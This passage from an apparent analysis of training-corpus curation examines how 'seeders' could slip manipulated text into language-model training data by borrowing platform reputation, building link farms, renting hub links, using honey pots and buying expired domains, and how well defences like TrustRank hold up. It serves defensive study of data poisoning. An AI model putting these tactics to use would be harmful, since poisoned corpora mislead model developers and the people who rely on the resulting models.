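Using the private section as well would still count an ordinary spam domain as one site, but it would split Blogspot into hundreds of thousands of sites that are free to create. What counts as a site would also depend on domain owners' requests, since they submit the private entries themselves, according to a contributor on Mozilla's bug tracker. A platform whose owner never applied would still count as one site, while a seeder who got a domain accepted could turn its free hosts into separate sites.

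A builder can rate blogs separately by their text without recomputing anything, because Common Crawl's page index has one column for the registered domain and another for the "private domain", which treats each Blogspot blog as its own site. For link scores, the host graph already has a node for each blog it covers. The registered domain is still easier to look up. The free website *CC rank checker* converts any subdomain to its registered domain before showing a rank, so a seeder can compare platforms in seconds.

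### Subdomains and paths

Some platforms give each author a subdomain, and others put the author's name or the page's number in the URL path. GitHub does both. A user's projects are under github.com/ryebread, but their website can be at ryebread.github.io. In the host graph, the website has its own node, while the projects share the github.com node with millions of others.

Common Crawl publishes counts of pages and hosts for the 500 registered domains with the most pages in its December 2025 crawl. The averages in the last column show how differently the two arrangements divide the evidence.

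| Platform | Arrangement | Pages | Hosts | Pages per host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blogspot.com | Subdomains | 19,366,654 | 243,824 | 79 |
| github.io | Subdomains | 292,857 | 26,018 | 11 |
| substack.com | Subdomains | 266,305 | 41,284 | 6 |
| wixsite.com | Subdomains | 282,467 | 84,530 | 3 |
| youtube.com | Paths | 273,565 | 11 | 24,870 |
| github.com | Paths | 248,995 | 42 | 5,928 |

Rating each host separately works reasonably well for an average Blogspot blog, which has 79 pages to sample, but less well for an average Wix site, which has only three. Host ratings are useless on YouTube, where nearly 25,000 pages by different people share each host. Paths don't help there either, because a video's usual address doesn't include the name of its channel. Reddit's paths include the forum and the thread, but not the people who wrote the comments. GitHub is easier because the first part of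 the path is the account name. A builder who scores paths therefore needs a separate rule for each platform, and has to update it when the platform changes its addresses.

Blogspot alone supplied 0.89% of the crawl, more than four times as many pages as Wikipedia. Adding 24 other blog, wiki and free-website hosts from the same table brings the total to 26.8 million pages, or 1.2%. This total underestimates how much text comes from platforms because it leaves out smaller hosts, blogs with their own domain names, platforms that give each user a path instead of a subdomain, and the separate Reddit and GitHub collections that some corpora add.

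Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Twitter and Reddit are missing from the 500 domains, despite their high link ranks. Facebook blocks the crawler, and Common Crawl notes that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its archive. A post on the best-linked host may therefore never reach a corpus made from this crawl. A seeder would have a better chance with a Blogspot blog, which also gets blogspot.com's rank if the corpus builder scores pages by registered domain.

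### Borrowed reputation in web search

Suppose a corpus builder gives pages from the best-linked domains a source weight of 3 and pages from domains with few links a weight of 0.5. A seeder who publishes 100 pages on a new domain gets the exposure of 50 pages with a weight of 1. Publishing the same text on a well-linked platform gets the exposure of 300 such pages, six times as much.

Search engines have already had to deal with people who exploit this difference, a practice marketers call parasite SEO (search engine optimization, the work of raising a page's rank). Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* describes a spammer paying a publisher to show the spammer's content. *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (Rijo, 2026) gives the examples of coupons in a folder on a national newspaper's domain and casino reviews under a university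 address.

Google announced a policy against site reputation abuse in March 2024 and began enforcing it in May. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) defines this abuse as publishing third-party pages on a site to exploit the host's ranking signals. Some publishers had licensing deals with the suppliers of such pages or owned part of the suppliers' business, but Google decided that the content was still third-party, however involved the host was. Freelance articles and users' posts are third-party content too, but they break the rule only if someone uses them to exploit the host's reputation. Search Engine Roundtable reported that, as of that November, Google enforced the policy only through manual actions, in which staff review cases and impose penalties. The policy is hard to apply to a corpus of billions of pages, because enforcing it means working out why each page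 is there.

Google's systems also look for sections that are independent of a site's main content or starkly different from it, and rank them as if they were standalone sites, regardless of why they were published. These sections lose any boost from the rest of the site but aren't penalized. A section can be any part of the site that appears separate, whether a path or a subdomain. When Google does penalize pages, moving them to another subdomain of the same site doesn't satisfy it and may lead it to act against more of the site.

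Publishers complained that the penalties had cost them revenue. The European Commission opened an investigation on 13 November 2025, according to Reuters' *Google hit with EU antitrust investigation into its spam policy* (2025). The investigation was under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates very large platforms, and The Current reported that the Commission hoped to finish within 12 months. Before the Commission finished, Google announced in *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) that from 30 August, manual actions would no longer affect results for users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may still separate the section there so that, over time, it ranks on its own.

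*Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the change as an attempt to settle the case. The Commission welcomed the change and said it would keep monitoring how Google applied the new rules, according to *Google пішла на поступки ЄС через політику боротьби зі спамом* (InternetUA, 2026).

Rijo points out that a penalty pushes a page below the position it would otherwise have, while separation only removes the boost it was getting from its host site. Separation is the better model for a corpus builder because if a legitimate section is separated by mistake, its pages can still be included on their own merits. The method is weaker against a seeder whose content resembles the rest of the site. A casino review stands out on a university's website, but a paid political article may look much like the other articles in a newspaper's opinion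 section.

The search case shows that people will pay to borrow a site's reputation, but not how much seeded text enters training corpora this way. Google's policy concerns search results, and Google mentions "numerous cases" without giving a count.

### Remedies and what they cost

A hypothetical platform shows how the main remedies compare. It has 100,000 honest accounts with ten pages each, and a quarter of the accounts are less than a year old. A seeder opens 100 accounts and publishes 100 pages on each. All pages are the same length and pass the text filters.

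| Rule | Honest pages, counting repeats | Seeded pages, counting repeats | Seeded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 3 for the whole platform | 3,000,000 | 30,000 | 0.99% |
| Weight of 1 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.99% |
| At most 200,000 pages from the platform, chosen at random | 198,020 | 1,980 | 0.99% |
| At most five pages per account | 500,000 | 500 | 0.10% |
| Only accounts at least a year old | 750,000 | 0 | 0% |

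Lowering the platform's weight or capping its total reduces seeded and honest text in the same proportion. With *h* honest pages, *s* seeded pages and a cap of *C* pages, the expected number of seeded pages admitted is *C* × *s*/(*h* + *s*). A seeder can therefore recover most of the loss by writing more. Publishing 40,000 pages instead of 10,000 would raise the number admitted from 1,980 to about 7,700.

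A blanket cut to blog hosts would also affect some languages more than others. The crawl count covers Blogspot and 24 other hosts. Ten of those 24 are Japanese, Korean or Taiwanese blog services, and they hold 45% of the 24 hosts' pages. Capping every platform's weight at 1 is a gentler option that removes the boost for a famous domain without penalizing people who publish there because they can't afford their own.

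The limit per account works much better until the seeder learns about it. The seeder could then spread the same 10,000 pages over 2,000 accounts, and every page would get in. Because the rule also removes half the honest text, the seeded share would be 1.96%, about twice what it was with no limit. The rule is useful only if extra accounts are hard to open, for example because the platform requires a different phone number for each. It also removes most of the work of honest authors who write a lot.

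Account age works in a similar way. A minimum age at least makes a seeder open accounts a year early or buy old ones, but a seeder who does either would then supply 1.32% of the admitted text. Also requiring a history of earlier posts adds little work when a language model can write them. Among honest users, the age rule mainly hurts newcomers, including anyone who joined to write about a recent event.

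Both account rules need information that a crawl often lacks. The platform has joining dates, login records and moderators' decisions, but a crawled post may show only a user name. The builder would have to fetch the profile page or get data from the platform. A simpler method is to check shortly before training whether the account still exists, since moderators may have removed it after the crawl. This takes one request per account, but it also flags honest people who deleted their own accounts.

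Scoring each path or subdomain separately prevents a new author from getting the platform's link score. However, it leaves little evidence for each score, as on Wix, and requires a separate rule for each platform. It also makes links between subdomains unreliable, because one person can open a hundred blogs and link them all to one another. A builder who scores these smaller units should therefore ignore links from the same platform.

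The easiest remedy is to ignore the platform's reputation and judge its pages by their text alone. This would sacrifice little, since choosing the best-linked hosts hasn't improved models so far. A seeder would gain nothing from the platform's fame, and a good page on an unknown blog would have the same chance as one on a well-known site. The drawback is that curators could no longer use account history and links to flag a well-written page as suspicious.

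## What it costs to raise a site's link score

Curators can use links to flag suspicious sites only if a good link score is hard to fake, and the difficulty depends on which score they use. PageRank rises with the number of sites that link to a target, even if nobody links to those sites, so a link farm can raise it. A link farm has almost no effect on harmonic centrality, but one link from a well-placed site can raise a new site's harmonic score from zero into the millions.

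### What a farm does to PageRank

Take a farm of *k* nodes that link only to a target, which links back to all of them. No outside site links to the target or the farm. If *N* is the number of nodes in the whole graph and α is the damping factor, each farm node has a PageRank *q* and the target has a PageRank *p*, where

*q* = (1 − α)/*N* + α*p*/*k*

*p* = (1 − α)/*N* + α*kq*.

Each farm node passes everything it can to the target because it has no other links. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

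*p* = (1 + α*k*) / ((1 + α)*N*).

The average node has a PageRank of 1/*N*. With α = 0.85 and *k* = 1,000, the target's PageRank is therefore 851/1.85, or about 460, times the average. Dangling nodes, which these equations leave out, would make the farm more effective, because the surfer jumps to a random node after each one and so lands on the farm more often.

Much of the target's score comes from its links back to the farm. Without them, its score would be only 128 times the average. A surfer who reaches the target follows one of these links to a farm node and then returns, unless a random jump intervenes, and so visits the target 3.6 times on average instead of once.

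Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) proved in *Link Spam Alliances* which structure gives a single target page the highest PageRank for a link farm of a given size. Farm pages must link only to the target, the target must link only to farm pages, and all links from outside must go to the target. The target's links back also let a crawler that finds it through one outside link find every other page in the farm. This regular structure is easy to detect, so careful spammers vary it and accept a slightly lower score.

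Links from outside sites can replace part of the farm. By the same calculation, a link from a site with PageRank *r* and *L* outgoing edges adds as much PageRank as *rN*/((1 − α)*L*) farm nodes. For a site with 10,000 times the average PageRank, that is 667 farm nodes if it links to 100 other sites, but less than a tenth of one node if it links to a million.

Two farms can also work together. If each has 1,000 nodes and they work separately, each farm's target has 460 times the average PageRank. If the targets stop linking back to their farms and link only to each other, both rise to 851 times the average. The two groups' total PageRank stays the same, but the farm nodes have less of it. A seeder with several sites to promote can do this without a partner.

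Larger alliances don't always benefit every member. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina calculated the scores for ten farms of 1,000 to 10,000 pages whose targets linked to one another in a ring. The largest farm's target scored lower than it would have alone. When every target linked to every other, all ten gained, and the smallest gained the most.

### One link from a hub

A farm of 1,000 new nodes adds at most 1,000 to the target's harmonic centrality, and links from the target back to the farm don't raise it.

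A hub is a site that many others can reach in a few links. If a new site has no other incoming links, one link from a hub adds 1 to its score for the hub itself and at least 1/(*d* + 1) for each other site that can reach the hub in *d* links.

Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs April, May, and June 2026* (2026) reports 30.0 million domains in the well-connected core of its domain graph. If all of them were two links from a hub, they would add about 15 million to the hub's score. A new site linked from that hub would be three links from each of them, so they would add about 10 million to its score. To add as much with a link farm, a seeder would need 10 million domains, and Common Crawl would have to crawl all of them. Its August 2026 crawl covered only 33.1 million domains.

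The site's rank improves less than its raw score suggests, because nearly every site that the core can reach has a score in the millions. A site four links from the core gets 7.5 million from it, and a site five links away still gets 6 million, so the new site's 10 million may be an ordinary score. A site that already had 7.5 million would gain only a third from the hub's link, and would overtake only the sites with scores between 7.5 million and 10 million.

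Raising the score much further is difficult because bringing a domain from three links away to two adds only 1/6. Going from 10 million to 12 million would require shortening the paths from 12 million domains in this way. A second link from a similar hub barely helps, since the core is three links away by that route too. The seeder would need direct links from sites that together have incoming links from about 12 million domains.

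Harmonic centrality resists link farms at every threshold, but its resistance to a single good link depends on how high the corpus builder sets the threshold. One good link may get a new site past a rule that excludes only poorly linked sites, but it won't put the site among the thousand most central.

The cost per site can also be very low, because harmonic centrality does not divide a hub's score among the sites it links to. If the hub links to 1,000 manufactured sites, each gets the same 10 million. If it links to only one, and that site links to the other 999, those 999 are four links from the core and still get 7.5 million each. PageRank would split whatever the hub passed on among the 1,000 sites.

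### Comparing the costs

The table assumes that registering a domain costs $10 a year and that creating hosts under it is free. The hub has 10,000 times the average PageRank, and the calculations again leave out dangling nodes.

| Links to the new site | PageRank, compared with the average | Harmonic centrality | Cost of the links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hosts under one other domain, in the host graph | 460 times | 1,000 | $10 |
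| The same hosts, in the domain graph | 1 time | 1 | $10 |
| 1,000 separate domains, in the domain graph | 460 times | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| One hub that links to 100 domains | 85 times | 10 million | The price of one link |
| One hub that links to a million domains | 0.16 times | 10 million | The price of one link |

The theoretical work on link spam doesn't give a market price for the last column. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina list a farm's expenses as domain registration, hosting, hardware and time, without amounts. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Gwendolyn Farach-Colton, Martín Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) includes the cost of acquiring existing sites in its formal model, but scales the costs to sum to 1 instead of giving them in dollars.

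A farm becomes the better choice when renting a link costs more than registering the domains it replaces. Under PageRank, the link from the hub with 100 outgoing edges replaces 667 farm domains, which would cost $6,670 a year, so a seeder would save money by renting the link for anything less. Under harmonic centrality, the same link replaces 10 million domains, which would cost $100 million a year in registration fees, more than almost any realistic price for a link.

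A link can also be free. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina note that spammers can get links from sites they don't control, such as web directories and unmoderated bulletin boards. Even a link in an old forum thread counts in Common Crawl's graph if the crawler fetches the thread. Finding a suitable page may then take most of the effort.

Link buyers can check a site's score before paying by using Common Crawl's public lookup tool, which covers the top 1,000 domains. They can also buy a lapsed domain that still has incoming links, instead of paying someone to add a link.

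### Hosts and registered domains

A builder should prefer scores for registered domains when farms are the main concern, as the first two rows of the table show. The seeder has to register 1,000 domains to get the same PageRank in the domain graph as in the host graph. This raises the cost of the farm about a thousandfold, to $10,000, although that would not stop a well-funded seeder.

A site owner doesn't have to create hosts individually, because a wildcard setting in the domain name system can direct every possible name under a domain to the owner's server. If each page on such a site links to 1,000 random host names, a crawler has a billion pages waiting after three rounds of following links, according to Cui, Sparkman and colleagues (2018) in *Unsupervised Domain Ranking in Large-Scale Web Crawls*. Early versions of their crawler, IRLbot, regularly got stuck on such sites.

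In *Agnostic Topology-Based Spam Avoidance in Large-Scale Web Crawls*, Sparkman, Lee and Loguinov gave each registered domain a crawling budget based on how many other domains linked to it. Grouping hosts by domain reduced 641 million hosts to 89 million domains in a 2007 crawl of 6.3 billion pages. Like Common Crawl, they ignored repeated links between the same two domains.

Common Crawl found a much larger imbalance ten years later. Its graph for August to October 2017 had 5.1 billion hosts but only 93 million domains, and Nagel estimated that at least half the hosts might belong to link spam clusters. The 300,000 spam domains that held 44% of the host graph would make up about 0.3% of the domain graph.

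Most of those hosts were probably little more than names. The October crawl reached only 70,000 of the 300,000 spam domains and captured 56 million pages from them, so at least 97% of the 2.25 billion hosts had no page in the crawl. Hosts that the crawler has never visited can't raise another host's harmonic centrality. Common Crawl announced that it would start penalizing pages from the spam domains.

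The graph for April to June 2026 can't contain a cluster of that size. It has 247.3 million hosts and 121.1 million domains, or about two hosts per domain, down from 55 in 2017. Much spam could still remain, since a farm made of separate registered domains wouldn't affect the ratio much, and the release doesn't include an estimate of spam. Some domains also have two hosts only because Common Crawl now counts www.example.com and example.com separately.

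Junk names can also help a seeder whose site scores poorly, if the corpus builder uses percentiles. A crawled page can link to invented host names, and each becomes a node, normally with a slightly lower harmonic score than the host linking to it. A host ranked 120 millionth out of 240 million is at the edge of the top half. Adding 240 million names below it would move it to the edge of the top quarter without changing its score. Calculating percentiles only among crawled hosts would prevent this.

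### How the scores handled real spam

Sparkman and colleagues also tested how well different scores kept spam out of the highest ranks. They calculated four scores for the 89 million domains, opened each score's top 1,000 sites in a browser, and judged which were spam. The first score was PageRank. The second, weighted in-degree, gave each domain one vote to divide equally among the domains it linked to. The third counted the domains exactly one link away, and the fourth counted those exactly two links away.

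| Score | Spam domains in the top 1,000 | Position of the first |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank | 49 | 4 |
| Weighted in-degree | 39 | 2 |
| Domains one link away | 9 | 25 |
| Domains two links away | 1 | 718 |

The two worst scores divide a site's support among its outgoing links, which Sparkman and colleagues think is why they did badly. Popular sites get many of their links from pages that also link to many other sites, so each link passes on very little. A spam site can compete by collecting links from domains that link to almost nothing else. One of the spam sites near the top of both lists was sedoparking.com. Its name suggests a service for parked domains, which are registered but hold little except advertising. Thousands of parked domains that all link to the same company would have nearly the same structure as a link farm, even if nobody had built them to raise a score.

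Cui and colleagues repeated the comparison on ClueWeb09, a separate crawl of a billion pages, and got a similar result. Counting domains two links away let only two spam sites into the top 1,000, while PageRank and the divided vote let in at least 30 on each crawl. They also checked the first crawl's rankings against a blocklist of domains advertised in spam email, and counting domains two links away again did best.

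Neither paper tested harmonic centrality, but the results are encouraging for it. Its formula includes the two counts that did best in the test, and it doesn't divide a site's support among the sites it links to.

The tests are weaker evidence about a seeder who knows which score is in use, because the sites dated from a period when PageRank was the best-known target for link spammers. Spammers then had little reason to raise a count of domains two links away. That count has the same weakness as harmonic centrality. In the 2007 crawl, 2.9 million domains linked to microsoft.com, so one link from Microsoft would have put nearly 2.9 million domains two links away from an unknown site.

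Sparkman and colleagues also defined spam narrowly, as sites that tried to install malware or consisted mainly of links meant to earn money from clicks. A manufactured news site with readable articles probably wouldn't have counted as spam. They didn't try to detect hidden links or link farms, because a person can't see those by opening a site's front page.

### Why a better formula is not enough

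In a Sybil attack, one person pretends to be many. A link farm is an example, since links from one owner's sites look like independent recommendations. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) reviews the main theoretical results on these attacks. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can prevent Sybil attacks except under unrealistic assumptions. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function is sybilproof, though some asymmetric ones are.

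A symmetric function depends only on the pattern of links, so renaming the sites doesn't change the score at any position in the graph. PageRank in its original form, harmonic centrality and in-degree are all symmetric. An asymmetric function treats at least one site specially, for example by measuring every other site's distance from it.

Farach-Colton and colleagues give a short proof of a closely related result. In it, a spammer copies the entire web graph, creating one fake site for each real one and the same links between the fakes. The two halves have identical link patterns, so a symmetric score has to treat them equally, and the spammer gets half the total score without acquiring any real sites. The argument also covers formulas that break ties arbitrarily, because one half must still get at least half the score, and if the formula has no information about which sites to trust, that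 half could be the fake one.

One measure of a ranking's spam resistance compares what a spammer pays for existing sites with the share of the total score the spammer obtains. The model treats new sites as free to create, so any ranking that doesn't account for which sites are trusted has zero resistance, because a spammer can get some score without paying.

A large attack on the real web can still be expensive, even with zero resistance in this sense. Copying only the 30.0 million domains in the core would cost $300 million a year at $10 each. Copying the core of the host graph would avoid most of the fees, but the crawler would also have to visit the copies of its 36.3 million hosts, nearly as many hosts as Common Crawl reaches in a month.

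The proof rules out making link scores safe just by counting links more cleverly, because no count can distinguish a real web from a perfect copy. Registration fees and crawl limits make a copy expensive, but they don't make it any easier to distinguish.

Someone therefore has to specify which sites are real, or at least name a few. In the extreme case, the builder scores only trusted sites and gives all others zero. Farach-Colton and colleagues show that this is the only kind of ranking a spammer can't exploit, however much they spend, provided that the trusted sites stay honest. It is also an allowlist, so it excludes nearly every honest site that nobody has checked.

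## Spreading trust and distrust through links

Checking a few sites can help to judge many others if good sites rarely link to bad ones. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) based a score on this assumption in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*. People vet a small set of seed sites, and TrustRank passes trust from the good ones along their links. Anti-TrustRank starts from known spam and passes distrust back to the sites that link to it.

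### How the two scores work

TrustRank is PageRank with one change. When the imagined surfer stops following links, the next jump goes to a random seed instead of a random site. The trust of site *v* is

T(*v*) = (1 − α) *d*(*v*) + α Σ T(*u*)/*L*(*u*).

If there are *s* good seeds, *d*(*v*) is 1/*s* for each of them and 0 for every other site. The sum, *L*(*u*) and α (usually 0.85) are the same as in PageRank.

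Trust falls with distance from the seeds because each step multiplies it by α. Each site also divides its trust among its links, since people who add hundreds of links probably take less care over each one. A site that can't be reached by following links from a seed gets zero trust, even if it is a good site.

Anti-TrustRank runs the same calculation with every link reversed and lets the surfer jump only to known spam. The distrust of site *u* is

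A(*u*) = (1 − α) *d*(*u*) + α Σ A(*v*)/*I*(*v*).

Here *d* is shared among the spam seeds, the sum is over the sites that *u* links to, and *I*(*v*) is the number of sites that link to *v*. A site that is not a seed can get distrust only through its outgoing links.

### One bad link

Gyöngyi and colleagues illustrate TrustRank with a web of seven pages. Pages 1 to 4 are good and pages 5 to 7 are spam. The links are 1→2, 2→3, 2→4, 3→2, 4→5, 5→6, 5→7 and 6→3. Only 4→5 leads from a good page to a spam page. A spammer could have posted such a link on an unmoderated message board.

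An expert checks pages 2, 4 and 5 and finds only 2 and 4 good, so those two become the trust seeds. The table also includes Anti-TrustRank, with page 5 as its seed, and shows what happens to both scores without the bad link.

| Page | Trust | Trust without the bad link | Distrust | Distrust without the bad link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (good) | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 2 (good) | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0 |
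| 3 (good) | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 4 (good) | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 5 (spam) | 0.13 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 6 (spam) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 7 (spam) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bad link gives page 5 more trust than page 3, a good page. It does more damage to Anti-TrustRank, because all four good pages end up with more distrust than spam pages 6 and 7. Page 7 has no outgoing links, so no distrust can reach it.

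A web this small exaggerates the problem for TrustRank. If page 4 also linked to 99 good pages, it would pass only a hundredth as much trust to page 5. Those extra links would change page 4's distrust much less, because Anti-TrustRank splits page 5's distrust equally among the pages that link to it, and page 4 is still the only one.

### Tests on search spam

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had crawled by August 2003. To find useful seeds, they ran PageRank with the links reversed, which favours sites that lead to many others. Many of the top candidates were spam, because spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large catalogue of websites. The researchers therefore kept only candidates listed in a major web directory. One researcher then checked 1,250 sites by hand and accepted 178, each run by an identifiable body such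 as a government, university or company.

For the test, they divided the sites into 20 bands by PageRank, each with 5% of the total PageRank, and drew 50 sites from each. Of the 1,000 sites, 613 were good, 135 were spam and the rest were unusable. The unusable ones included 22 hosts of personal pages, which had too many authors for a single label. Almost 20% of the second PageRank band was spam. When they ranked the sites by TrustRank instead and kept the same number of sites in each band, the top five bands had almost no spam.

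Further down the ranking, TrustRank was much less useful. A threshold below the tenth band would throw out 45% of the good sites in the sample and still let in about two fifths of the spam. Of the sites it kept, 86% would be good, compared with 82% of the whole sample. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank could not tell the good ones among them from the bad. *Topical TrustRank* points out that the method also favours large communities that are heavily represented among the seeds. In the comparison by Cui and colleagues, simple counts of nearby linking domains clearly beat both TrustRank and PageRank.

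Castillo, Donato and colleagues (2006), in *Know your Neighbors*, combined links with text to detect spam. They used 77.9 million pages from about 11,400 British hosts, of which volunteers labelled 4,046 as normal and 1,447 as spam. A low ratio of TrustRank to PageRank was a good sign of spam, since it meant a site's PageRank came from outside the trusted part of the web. Used alone as a filter, however, the ratio had a false positive rate of around 25%, so it would discard about 1,000 of the normal hosts.

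How quickly a page gained supporters with link distance was also a useful sign of spam. For most normal pages, the number of supporters grew by a factor of at least about 2.2 with each additional link, up to four links away. For many spam pages, the smallest of these growth factors was between 1.3 and 1.7. A link farm can supply many direct links to a page, but few other sites link to the farm.

Castillo and colleagues gave a classifier 140 link features for each host and 24 text features for each page. Linked hosts tended to be either both spam or both normal, and accuracy improved when the classifier also used its own predictions for a host's neighbours. Some text features were less useful than they had been on earlier data. Average word length, for example, had separated spam from normal pages well in an earlier dataset but was almost identical for the two groups in this one.

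### The need for clean seed lists

Plain PageRank can let spam reach the top of a ranking. Castillo and colleagues report that when Eiron and colleagues ranked 100 million pages by PageRank, 11 of the top 20 were pornographic pages that had got there through link manipulation. Trust scores are meant to prevent this, but they depend on good seeds.

In *Page Rank in 2025*, Bertasi (2025) asked Common Crawl's users for feedback on a project to find lapsed domains worth buying. Nagel replied that he had found TrustRank and Anti-TrustRank hard to use because they need very clean seed lists. Large, good domains can contain links to spam, as Bertasi had pointed out, and spam sites are so short-lived that a seed list that worked one month may fail the next. Computing power is less of an obstacle, since according to Nagel a laptop with 32 GiB of memory can process Common Crawl's domain graph of about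 100 million nodes.

A large, good domain can end up with a bad score because the distrust formula adds up links to spam sites and doesn't offset them with links to good ones. Suppose each link to a spam site adds one unit of distrust. An encyclopedia that links to a million sites, 1,000 of them spam, gets 1,000 units, while a link farm that links only to ten spam sites gets ten.

One possible fix is to scale distrust by the share of a domain's links that go to spam. In the example, that share is 0.1% for the encyclopedia and 100% for the farm site, so their scores become 1 and 10, and the farm site correctly looks worse. But a spammer can easily reduce the share by linking to reputable sites. If the farm site adds 990 such links, its score falls to 0.1, and the encyclopedia again looks worse. Gyöngyi and colleagues had already noticed that spam pages often link to good ones.

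### Learning from rated sites

TrustRank fixes in advance how trust moves along links. A builder can instead train a model on sites that people have rated, to predict ratings from link patterns. Carragher and colleagues did this for news sites, using 3,211 labelled domains and, for each one, the ten sites that linked to it most often and the ten it linked to most often. They also used 24 attributes, such as how many .edu domains link to a site, from Ahrefs, which sells link data.

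On a separate set of 137 sites, their classifier reached an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of flagged sites that are unreliable with the share of unreliable sites that the classifier flags, and a perfect score is 1. The result is impressive, but the set is small, and because 79 of its sites are unreliable, flagging every site would score 0.73. No single attribute they describe comes close to separating reliable sites from unreliable ones. For example, the share of a site's incoming links from .edu domains had a correlation of only 0.09 with reliability.

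The researchers also removed every site with fewer than 10,000 incoming links from their main dataset, because such sites were unlikely to be influential. A new manufactured site would normally fall below that limit, so high accuracy on this dataset is weak evidence of how well the method would catch one.

Williams, Carragher and Carley (2024), in *Bridging Social Media and Search Engines*, added Twitter posts to the link graph and found that this improved the discovery of unreliable sites. They began with 3.6 billion tweets about COVID-19, but after cleaning, the tweets mentioned only 2,475 of the 11,327 labelled domains.

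CrediBench, the dataset from Kondrup and colleagues, has much larger graphs. Its models predict a news site's merged expert score, from 0 to 1, and classify domains as credible or not. In the models that use only links, each domain starts with random numbers, so all the useful information has to come from the pattern of links. The table shows results for December 2024.

| Information used | Average error in expert score | Classification accuracy |
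|---|---|---|
| None (same answer for every site) | 0.167 | 53.0% |
| Domain name, judged by a language model | 0.162 | 52.8% |
| Simple link features | 0.145 | 56.0% |
| Link pattern | 0.128 | 68.9% |
| Text | 0.118 | 70.4% |
| Links and text | 0.111 | 83.6% |
| Links and text over three months | 0.107 | 85% |

Kondrup and colleagues report that error fell from 0.162 to 0.107 and accuracy rose from 56% to 85%, but the two comparisons use different baselines. The 56% accuracy comes from the model with simple link features, which had an error of 0.145 rather than 0.162.

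Links clearly contain some information about credibility, but they predict the expert scores less well than text does, and adding them to text reduces the error by only 0.007. They help much more with classification, where they add 13 points. The best model's average error is still about two thirds of the error from giving every site the same score, and its worst prediction was off by 0.515, about half the scale.

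The classification result mostly reflects phishing, since more than nine in ten of the labels come from phishing datasets. A model trained only on phishing labels scored 76.4% on the full test set, compared with 77.4% for one trained on all categories. A model trained only on misinformation labels scored 47.1%, worse than giving every site the same answer. The expert-score column, where the gain from links is small, is therefore more relevant to a corpus builder worried about propaganda.

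Models that use only links also go out of date quickly. One trained on the October graph was 73.0% accurate on that graph but 47.5% accurate on the November graph. The accuracy of a model that also used text fell only from 81.4% to 81.2%. Only 19% of the links found in any of the three monthly graphs were in all three, so a builder who relied on links alone would probably have to retrain the model for every crawl.

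Kondrup and colleagues also tested a version of Carragher and colleagues' method, and it was 50.0% accurate. This version used only the features they could compute from the crawl, so it isn't a fair test of the original. But the result suggests that a builder without Ahrefs' data shouldn't expect anything like the original accuracy.

### What it would cost to earn trust

None of these studies tested its scores against someone who knew about the scores and was trying to beat them. The older crawls contained real spam, but spammers had made it to fool the search engines of the time. The studies also didn't use their scores to choose training text for a language model, so it is unknown whether the scores would improve one.

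TrustRank removes the main advantage of a link farm, because a thousand new sites with no path from a seed have no trust to pass on. If the target already gets some trust from elsewhere, exchanging links with a farm can still multiply that trust by up to 3.6, as with PageRank, but one partner site has the same effect as a thousand.

A seeder would do better to get a link from a seed. In the AltaVista test, each of the 178 seeds had a trust score of at least 0.15/178. A seed that linked to 100 sites would pass each of them at least 0.85 × 0.15/(178 × 100), or 222 times the average trust of a site in that graph. Universities and companies are natural seeds, but many of them have student pages, wikis or support forums where outsiders can post links. Gyöngyi and colleagues also describe "honey pots", sites that offer something useful, such as copies of software documentation, to attract links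 from legitimate sites and pass the benefit to spam. A manufactured site with good baking articles could earn links the same way, even from people who are careful about what they link to.

Anti-TrustRank is even easier to avoid. If a seeder's manufactured site doesn't link to known spam, or to sites that lead to it, its distrust score stays at zero unless someone adds the site itself to the spam list.

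Carragher and colleagues argue that models like theirs have an advantage as machine-written text spreads, because they don't use the text. Better writing wouldn't change such a model's rating of a site, but a seeder can still copy the linking patterns of reliable sites. Convincing incoming links are harder to arrange than outgoing links, which the seeder can add freely.

Outsiders can also use Anti-TrustRank to harm an honest site by posting links to known spam in its comments or forum. A corpus builder who automatically removed the most distrusted domains could lose large, honest sites this way. Gyöngyi and colleagues suggested using scores like these to choose which pages an expert should examine. That would be a safer use of distrust, because a person would recognize a well-known encyclopedia at once.

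## Expired and aged domains as purchased trust

Link scores and trust scores belong to a domain name, and the name's owner can change. Owners pay for registration by the year, and when one stops paying, somebody else can take over the name, along with the links that other people made to the old site.

### After the owner stops paying

*Game of Registrars* (Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues, 2017) reports that an expired domain with a generic ending such as .com or .org can take up to 80 days to become available for anyone to register. The registrar, the company that sold the registration, can hold the expired name for up to 45 days at no cost. It usually takes the site offline or puts up a parking page, and the owner can still renew. If nobody renews or buys the name, the registrar deletes it. The old owner then has 30 days to recover it for a higher fee, and five days after that anyone can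 register it. *Domain Lifecycle*, a guide from the British registry Nominet, gives the same periods. Some country endings have a shorter recovery period or none.

Some registrars sell expired names before they would be deleted. In 2017, GoDaddy auctioned its customers' expired names from the 26th day after expiry. If a name is deleted, drop-catch services try to register it by flooding the registry with requests at the moment of release. The route a name takes determines whether its registration record shows any sign of a change of owner.

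| How the domain changes hands | Creation date afterwards |
|---|---|
| The owner sells it during an active registration | Unchanged |
| The registrar auctions it after expiry but before deletion | Unchanged |
| A drop-catch service registers it on deletion | New |
| Somebody registers it later | New |

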